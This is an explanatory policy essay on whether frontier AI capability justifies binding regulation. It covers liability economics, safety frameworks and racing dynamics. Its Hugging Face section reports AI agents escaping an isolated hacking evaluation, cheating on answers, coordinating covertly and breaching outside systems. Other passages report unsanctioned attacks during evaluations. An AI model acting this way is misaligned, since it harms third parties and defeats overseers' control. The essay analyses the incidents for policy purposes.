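# Mandatory rules for powerful AI: whether capability justifies them, and who should write them

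## The two questions and the terms they use

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as developers in the debate over regulation. Customers use the models to write software, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of the same skills would be useful to an attacker. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. This account comes from *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether abilities like this justify binding law,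 and about who should write it.

In December 2026 the disagreement in the United States has three main parties. One is the developers, who warn about their own products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Many industry leaders said in the autumn that governments could help supervise development, though nobody knows how much supervision the companies would accept.

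The White House relies on voluntary measures. It briefly considered a firmer approach after the Mythos release, when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order requiring models with serious security implications to be proven safe before public release. CSIS reports that the order President Trump issued in June instead set up a voluntary review. In September he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls, and in December officials met the signatories to set dates for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump has said he resists a slowdown because it would give China an advantage, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

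Democrats take control of Congress in January. They won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced models and clarify when a company is liable for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trump can veto those bills. To override him with every member voting, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so even a bill Trump was willing to sign would usually need some Republican support. That is possible. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's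 *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The Democrats have not yet settled on a bill.

### Whether to have rules, and who should write them

People in this dispute often argue about two questions at once. The first is whether a given level of capability justifies binding rules. The second is who should write them. The options are the developers, who know the systems best and would have to follow the rules; the government, which has the authority but may lack the knowledge; outside evaluators; or some mixture of these. The objection that companies would write the law to suit themselves addresses only the second question.

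Someone can answer yes to the first question and still distrust everyone who might write the rules. A woman who runs computer security for a hospital might think, after reading that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, that no developer should release a model with that skill until outsiders have checked it. She might also expect developers to write a rule that mostly burdens their smaller rivals, Congress to write one that is out of date by the time it passes, a federal agency to bend to whoever is president, and evaluators to go easy on the companies that pay them. She may settle for the least bad author, or want to split the job so that each author checks another. She may also decide that a rule from any of them would do more harm than no rule. Her answer to the second question would then affect her answer to the first, but she would have to argue for that conclusion separately.

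Surveys suggest that other people share her view. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,690 American adults, in which 89% supported mandatory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 43% said that the rules AI companies propose for their industry are mainly designed to benefit the companies. Because those shares add up to 132%, at least 32% of respondents must hold both views. This shows distrust only of rules proposed by companies, and there is weaker evidence that people who want rules distrust everyone who might write them. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 66% of respondents wanted more regulation and 17% trusted none of the listed possible regulators, but the published totals do not show whether any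 of the 17% are among the 66%.

Many people have no view on the second question, who should write the rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a survey with a probability-based sample. In the summer wave, 68% said government had done too little to regulate AI. The spring wave asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure.

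### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

A model's capability is what it can do when a competent person seriously tries to get it to, with good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. Its propensity is what it tends to do, including things nobody asked for. For example, a model may be able to break into a network but almost never try, or it may try often but be bad at it.

Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model's capabilities from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of abuse, and guard the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. They can also limit who can use a model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June, as Fortune (2026) reported.

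Risk combines how likely a harm is with how large it would be. The simplest measure multiplies the probability of each harm by its size and adds up the results. Capability affects both factors, but so do propensity, safeguards and the number of people with access, which is why two copies of one model can carry very different risks.

For example, suppose a model can carry out a damaging network attack in one of every five attempts, and ten of its millions of users would try to make it do so each year.

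With the safeguards on, the filter blocks 95% of those attempts, so the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.1 a year. If a thief copied the weights and gave the same ten people access without the safeguards, the expected number would rise to 10 × 0.2, or 2 a year. The risk from misuse would be twenty times higher, even though the model's capability had not changed.

Now suppose the developer never releases the model and runs it only inside the company. This removes the risk from the ten outsiders. But the company's own agents (copies of the model that work through tasks by themselves) complete 100,000 tasks a day, and in one task out of ten million an agent tries to attack a system outside its assignment. That makes between three and four attempts a year and, at the same success rate, about 0.7 successful attacks. This risk comes from propensity, so a filter on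 customers' requests does not reduce it. A public version would carry this risk too, in addition to the risk of misuse.

Something like the third case has already happened. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The breach began in an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The incident is strong evidence of capability, but it is harder to interpret as evidence of propensity because the evaluation, in OpenAI's words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". OpenAI had asked for hacking, though Hugging Face had not agreed to be the target. A law that covers only models offered to customers would not cover an unreleased model like this one.

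### Four kinds of text, and how one turns into another

A binding rule is a legal requirement that carries a penalty or an order for those who break it. A voluntary commitment is a promise that no court or agency can enforce as law. The September accord is a voluntary commitment. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

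Official guidance is a public body's statement of how it reads the law or what it recommends. It creates no new duty, but companies pay attention to it because it helps them predict what the body will do. Its reach can be disputed. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

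A technical standard, usually written by specialists in a standards body, specifies how to build, test or measure something. An AI standard might specify how to test whether a model can attack a power grid, and what counts as a pass. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does much of this work. It writes standards but does not police companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals before the new Congress, some of which would have NIST test models or set security standards for agents.

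A text from any of the three non-binding categories can gain legal force later, most simply through a contract. If a bank buys access to a model and the contract requires the developer to follow its own published safety policy, the bank can sue when the developer breaks the policy.

Courts can also give an industry standard legal weight. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a judge or jury may look at an industry standard, or at what the developer's competitors had promised, to decide what reasonable care was. A breach of the standard is evidence of negligence but does not settle the case. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers about a public promise, so a company that never made one is less exposed to such action. Baker Botts reports that the FTC has an open investigation into possible unfair or deceptive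 practices at several leading AI companies.

Finally, a legislature can refer to a standard in a statute or copy an existing practice into one. For example, in May 2024 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text about safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer sets out the severe risks of its models and what it will do about them. By the end of 2025, California and New York had passed laws that require these documents. CSIS finds that the state bills closest to industry practice became law and the more demanding ones failed. So developers had a hand in the content of these statutes.

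### How a rule becomes law

In the United States, Congress makes a statute by passing the same text in both chambers. The president then signs or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A statute often leaves the detail to an agency, which publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a regulation with the force of law. Courts can strike down the regulation if the agency exceeds the power Congress gave it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power, and a later president can cancel it, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. State laws apply to companies that do business in the state unless federal law displaces them, which is called preemption. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set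 up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, answered that a president has no authority to "eliminate" them. The White House can sometimes stop a state bill through political pressure when an order could not. In February it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there, and the bill died in the state Senate after passing a state House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

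In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, amend and adopt them. The AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, a kind of law that applies directly in every member state without national legislation. It states in fairly broad terms the duties of companies that offer general-purpose models, and a code of practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from developers, researchers and civil society groups, and companies can choose whether to sign it. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply and must show it by other means.

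Frontier developers already face binding duties in the EU and in California, where S.B. 53 requires them to publish a safety framework. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has approved a bill that goes further by requiring outside audits. No federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model, show the government the results or wait for permission before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In August the leading companies agreed to a further voluntary framework for government review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration kept the text from the public. General law still applies to all developers and can restrict them severely. On June 12 the government used export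 controls to block people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, under powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

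## Does dangerous capability create a need for rules?

People who call for binding rules often go straight from what a model can do to the law they want. The full argument has four premises:

1. Some frontier models can cause severe harm, or enable a person to cause it.
2. Much of that harm would fall on people who had no say in building or releasing the model and who could not get adequate compensation afterwards.
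3. Voluntary restraint by developers will not reliably prevent the harm.
4. Binding rules would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises are true, there should be binding rules of some kind. If any one is false, the argument fails, so evidence about capability is not enough, because it supports only the first. Suppose a model could do enormous damage, but only to its developer and to customers who had agreed to the risk. They could handle that risk through prices and contracts, and the state would have little reason to step in.

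### Attacks on computer networks

The clearest evidence of dangerous capability concerns hacking, and much of it comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", that the institute built to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted in April, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

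Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, so the test can't rank the two models. It does show that both can sometimes complete the whole simulated attack. The simulation was also easier to attack than a real network. Nobody was defending it, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems.

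The models have improved since. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, but a newer version of Mythos has cleared all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete is doubling: every 8 months as of November, and every 4.7 months as of the following February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen benchmarks and estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend.

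OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made a stronger claim in September, announcing that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's internal safety policy. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

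Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These were defended products, unlike the British simulation. But the published examples cover only one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" critical systems, so outsiders have to take part of the judgement on trust.

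### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to be working in isolation on 898 hacking puzzles. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of these had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on those puzzles found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for answers. Most had already obtained the correct answer to their puzzle by cheating, but kept going because they mistakenly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it. The attack on Hugging Face therefore did not improve their scores.

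About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool the company used to watch for intruders.

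The count of agents comes from three outside investigators who spent six days working at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. Six days is a short time to study so many messages, but because of their work, the public does not have to rely on OpenAI's word alone.

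Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the attack was a turning point, and calls it the first cyberattack that an AI conceived, designed and carried out (Toner 2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the talk of machines going rogue. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering that would have prevented the incident. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ordinary operation, whatever precautions their operators take.

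Toner and Khlaaf disagree about the cause of the incident, but both accounts require agents that were able to break in. If Khlaaf is right, lawmakers have a stronger reason to regulate how developers run their tests than to regulate models for their capabilities. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned against concluding from the incident simply that "we need regulation".

Other organisations have had similar incidents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing before release. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions during one of the British institute's own evaluations, and that the institute confirmed attacks on real people and organisations. The institute knew of no real-world harm. SecurityBrief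 UK reported that the institute stressed that the public could not buy the models in the form it had tested.

Tests of how likely the models are to do this have given mixed results. After the break-in, OpenAI set traps in a simulated version of the puzzles to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, fell for the traps in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, the AI Security Institute published results from different simulations, in which Astra attacked the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be correct because the scenarios differed, but a regulator who saw only one would get the wrong idea of how Astra behaves.

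The incidents are strong evidence that agents can get into real systems whose owners are trying to keep them out, but much weaker evidence of severe harm. Hugging Face lost code, credentials and some private data, which is serious for the company but far from a catastrophe. The agents were looking for test answers, and OpenAI began shutting them down once its security staff saw what was happening. Predicting severe harm to a hospital network or a power grid requires assuming that the same skills would work against those targets and that an agent or a criminal would use them to do damage. That inference seems reasonable, since many hospitals have weaker defences than a technology company, but nobody has observed such harm.

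### What a model adds to the tools people already have

A model that helps someone do harm may still add little risk, because that person might have succeeded with search engines, textbooks and existing software. Marginal risk is the additional harm a model makes possible beyond those tools. Suppose 100 people try to make a dangerous pathogen. Six would succeed with the internet alone, and eight with the internet and a model. The model adds two successes, so a law that stopped every use of it would still leave six.

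The answer depends on what one compares the model with. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model enables two more successes than the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only two, but together the models add twenty. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge one release, but a government that judged each release separately would never see a reason to act.

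Biology has the best direct measurement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Because both groups had the internet, the difference between their results measures what the models added.

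The researchers detected no benefit from the models on the main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. Models had been beating experts on written biology tests, and specialists surveyed before the results had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

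The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, and with so few people finishing in either group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some of the other results suggest that the models helped. In the AI group, 68.8% of people kept a cell culture alive and growing, against 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

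So the trial is good evidence against inferring danger directly from a written test, but it supports few conclusions about people with some training or about today's models, which are more than a year newer than those tested. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

It also applies poorly to hacking. A model can't culture cells, so a beginner has to follow its advice and do the lab work. An agent attacking a network does the work itself, and a hacking test is much closer to a real attack than a biology quiz is to making a real virus. The comparison with existing tools changes too. In July no person had set out to attack Hugging Face, so none of the harm would have happened without the agents.

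### The objection that capability is not power

The best-known case against regulating capability comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and reject treating it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They distinguish a model's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change things in the world. Power also depends on what people connect the model to, what they allow it to do and how well others can defend themselves. Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society. Because benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, they think policy should concentrate on deployment. They advise governments to regulate uses and strengthen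 defences, and to worry less about how fast capability grows.

In May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) applied this to the new hacking models in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay. They were answering Derek Thompson, a journalist who accepts much of their view of the economy but thinks AI's risks are different. Thompson argues that AI acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation to keep some products off the market.

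Kapoor and Narayanan agree that people could misuse AI, but they doubt that restricting access to it would work. Governments have had some success in limiting nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and the two think rival states can match the leading models within months. A restriction would also burden the company that made the tool instead of the criminal who misused it, and would deny the tool to everyone else, including people who would use it to find and repair flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan focus on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. They want governments to shift it toward defenders by investing in resilience, which spreads defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on a single barrier.

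This is a strong argument against relying on secrecy or bans. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon. If so, a law that kept one model off the market would delay the spread of these abilities only for a limited time. Even a short delay would help defenders, who need time to find and fix flaws before attackers can find them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and they place a proposal for it low on their scale of extraordinary measures.

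Much of their case that AI will change the economy slowly rests on how long organisations take to adopt a new technology. They also concede that attackers do not face the same delay, which limits how far the original argument reaches. Hospitals may need years to reorganise their work around a new model, while a criminal gang could start using it the day it comes out.

The July break-in poses a further difficulty for the advice to regulate uses, because OpenAI had never released the model that drove it. OpenAI did deploy the model in the relevant sense, by running it on powerful computers with a route to the internet, and the barriers that failed were outside the model, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack. But a rule that covers this kind of deployment has to govern what developers do inside their own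 companies. Lawmakers would also need a criterion for which companies and models the rule applies to, and capability is one obvious candidate.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary when it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The export controls of June 12, which the executive branch imposed on Anthropic's models without new legislation, have at least two of them. A statute requiring developers to secure their own test systems would have gone through Congress, would regulate the company whose agents did the damage, and, after July, would respond to harm that has already happened. Their objection is therefore much stronger against some binding rules than against others.

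### Whether the people harmed could sue

Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, thinks this is typical. Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause, and that competition pushes them to build ever more capable systems regardless of the consequences. But people harmed by somebody else's activity can already sue. A company that expected to pay for all the damage it caused would have a reason to prevent it, so a special rule would be unnecessary. The second premise is therefore true only if lawsuits work badly for harm caused by AI.

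The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when danger creates a need for rules. It compares liability, which makes a company pay after an accident, with regulation, which sets rules for it beforehand. The choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

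One argument for liability over regulation is that it leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands the risk better than an official would. AI developers usually do, because they built the systems and see how the models behave long before anyone else. A regulator who knows less may order an expensive precaution that does little. Still, the people who run a company do not always know what their staff know. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious that was, and they let the hacking tests resume.

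A company will also take too little care if its victims would not or could not sue it. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and told Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have found out whom to sue. Suing is harder when a criminal uses a model, because the victim has to find out which model it was and then persuade a court that the developer should pay for what the criminal did. If someone downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer may have no record of its use.

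A regulator has to pay its staff even in years without accidents, when courts would have no cases to hear. This cost could be a good reason to prefer liability in an industry with thousands of small firms, but it matters less for frontier AI because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

### A precaution that a company would skip

The remaining factor, whether a company could pay, matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000 billion dollars, and a precaution costing 0.5 billion dollars a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. The expected loss would fall from 2 billion dollars a year to 1 billion. That saving is twice the cost of the precaution, so society should want it.

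Now suppose that the company is worth 100 billion dollars, so it can lose no more than that. After a catastrophe it would go bankrupt, and its victims would bear the other 900 billion. The precaution reduces the company's own expected loss from 0.2 billion dollars a year to 0.1 billion. It would be paying 0.5 billion to save 0.1 billion, so it skips the precaution, even if nobody at the company is reckless or dishonest.

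Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, would not solve the problem. It helps victims who can't prove carelessness, but it can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. The calculation above already assumes strict liability, and the company would still take the precaution only if it had at least 500 billion dollars to lose, since 0.1% of 500 billion is 0.5 billion.

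Ordinary negligence law does slightly better in this example. Under negligence a careful company owes nothing, so taking the precaution would remove its whole expected payment of 0.2 billion dollars a year rather than half of it. The company would take the precaution if it had 250 billion dollars to lose, but would still skip it if it had only 100 billion. Negligence law has this advantage only if the court knows that the precaution existed and that a careful company would have used it.

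Compulsory insurance could solve the problem in theory. The company has no reason to buy 1,000 billion dollars of cover voluntarily when it can lose only 100 billion. If it had to buy full cover, a fair premium would be 2 billion dollars a year without the precaution and 1 billion with it, so the company would save 1 billion by spending 0.5 billion on the precaution. The table compares the four cases, in billions of dollars a year.

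| Who decides | Gain from the precaution | Cost | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, which bears the whole loss | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Company under strict liability | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Company under negligence law | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| Company with compulsory full insurance | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The insurer would have to check that the company was taking the precaution, distinguish a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance with no past catastrophes to learn from, and be able to pay 1,000 billion dollars if the worst happened. Smaller policies help less. Under strict liability, with 100 billion dollars of its own at stake, the company would need another 400 billion in cover before the precaution was worth buying. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957, plant operators must buy private insurance and pay into a shared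 fund after a serious accident, and the law caps what they owe beyond that. Compulsory insurance is itself a binding rule, so someone who proposes it has accepted that the state should step in and is arguing about how.

The example applies to some developers more than others. Google's parent company is worth far more than 500 billion dollars, so the threat of a lawsuit could be enough to make it take this precaution, provided that it expected victims to sue and win. If it thought they had only a one in ten chance of doing so, the precaution would save it at most 0.1 billion dollars a year under strict liability, and it would skip the precaution however rich it was. Smaller developers are worth too little for the threat to be enough, even if every lawsuit succeeds, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any developer.

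A regulator could order the precaution, and society would be 0.5 billion dollars a year better off. But if the regulator has misjudged the precaution and it cuts the chance of catastrophe only to 0.17%, it brings society 0.3 billion dollars a year in benefits and costs 0.5 billion, which is worse than if the regulator had done nothing. This is why Shavell's point about knowledge matters, and why he thought the best answer was often to use liability and regulation together.

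The calculation also leaves out every reason to be careful except the fear of paying damages. A company may take the precaution anyway because its staff insist on it, because customers would leave after an accident, or because its managers don't want to cause a disaster. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development without a court order while it strengthened its safeguards.

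## Can voluntary commitments do the job?

OpenAI's delay counts against the third premise, that voluntary restraint by developers will not reliably prevent severe harm, because it is a case of a company holding back when no law required it to. But to be reliable, restraint would also have to work when a rival is about to release a stronger model, and when nobody outside the company knows that anything is wrong.

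### How a safety framework works

A developer's most detailed voluntary commitments are usually in its safety framework. Anthropic published an early one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. When it announced the third version, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a way to deal with risks that do not exist when the company writes it but could emerge quickly afterwards. To do this in the original policy, Anthropic promised that if a model turned out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company would have certain safeguards in place before going further.

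The company first names a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It picks tests that should give warning before a model reaches that capability, and repeats them as it trains stronger models. It also decides in advance how well it would have to guard the weights and block misuse of a model that capable. Anthropic called these requirements AI Safety Levels. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not meet them before reaching the next level. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

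Suppose a company promises that before it releases a model with this biological capability, its filters will stop 99% of attempts by experts to get round them. Tests then show that a new model has the capability and that the filters stop only 95%. Under the framework, the company has to wait. But it could instead decide that the test exaggerated what the model can do, decide that 95% is good enough for now, or amend the framework. The company's own managers make all of these decisions, perhaps a few weeks before a competitor's launch.

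### Why a company might race anyway

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, can each restrain themselves by waiting until their safeguards are ready, or race by going ahead without them. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the two companies, with A's result first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B restrains, company A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although both would have preferred to restrain and get 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to restrain doesn't change the outcome, because neither is penalized for breaking the promise.

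Now suppose a law penalizes racing. Racing is worth 1 more than restraint in both columns, so an expected penalty above 1 makes restraint the better choice. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the company. A regulator that catches one breach in four therefore needs a fine above 4. If the expected penalty is only 0.8, both companies still race. Each ends up with 1.2 instead of 2, and the government collects some money without making anyone safer.

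The law also has to cover both companies. If B is in China, where the regulator can't fine it, A restrains itself to avoid the fine and gets 1, while B races and gets 4. This is Trump's objection to a slowdown, and in this game he is right. The objection is weaker if A starts far ahead, because A can wait for a while without losing its lead. Trump has said that the United States is "leading by a lot", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If so, American companies could be somewhat more careful without losing their lead.

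The game is also played only once, whereas real developers release models every few months and can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A company that races first gains 1 in that round, because it gets 4 instead of 3, but loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If there is a better than even chance of another round each time, the company can expect more than one later round, so it does better by holding back, even without a law.

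This is the best theoretical argument for voluntary commitments, but it works only if each company can see what its rivals are doing. A training run inside a rival's data centre is harder to see than a product launch. A company that expects one breakthrough to win the contest also has less reason to worry about later rounds. Competitors who openly agree to slow down may also face challenges under antitrust law, which restricts agreements that limit competition. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

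Finally, the payoffs could be wrong. If racing led to accidents that lowered the company's payoff by more than 1 on average, through lost customers or stolen secrets, the company would restrain itself out of self-interest.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", the general term for situations like the one in the table. It argues that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so one company cannot keep it low alone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic also cited the speed of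 AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules.

The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The company says it does not expect to provide the additional safety alone. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, both because it excuses the company for dropping a promise and because the company has campaigned for regulation. But that promise had earned Anthropic much of its reputation, so giving it up suggests that the competitive pressure is real.

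Its reasoning has some force, because a halt at Anthropic prevents less harm if a rival's equally dangerous model is already on the market. But every developer can reason this way about the others, just as each of the ten developers in the earlier example could truthfully call its own contribution small.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the change. Its author refers to Anthropic as "we" but is giving a personal view, and points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of bad faith, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many people thought.

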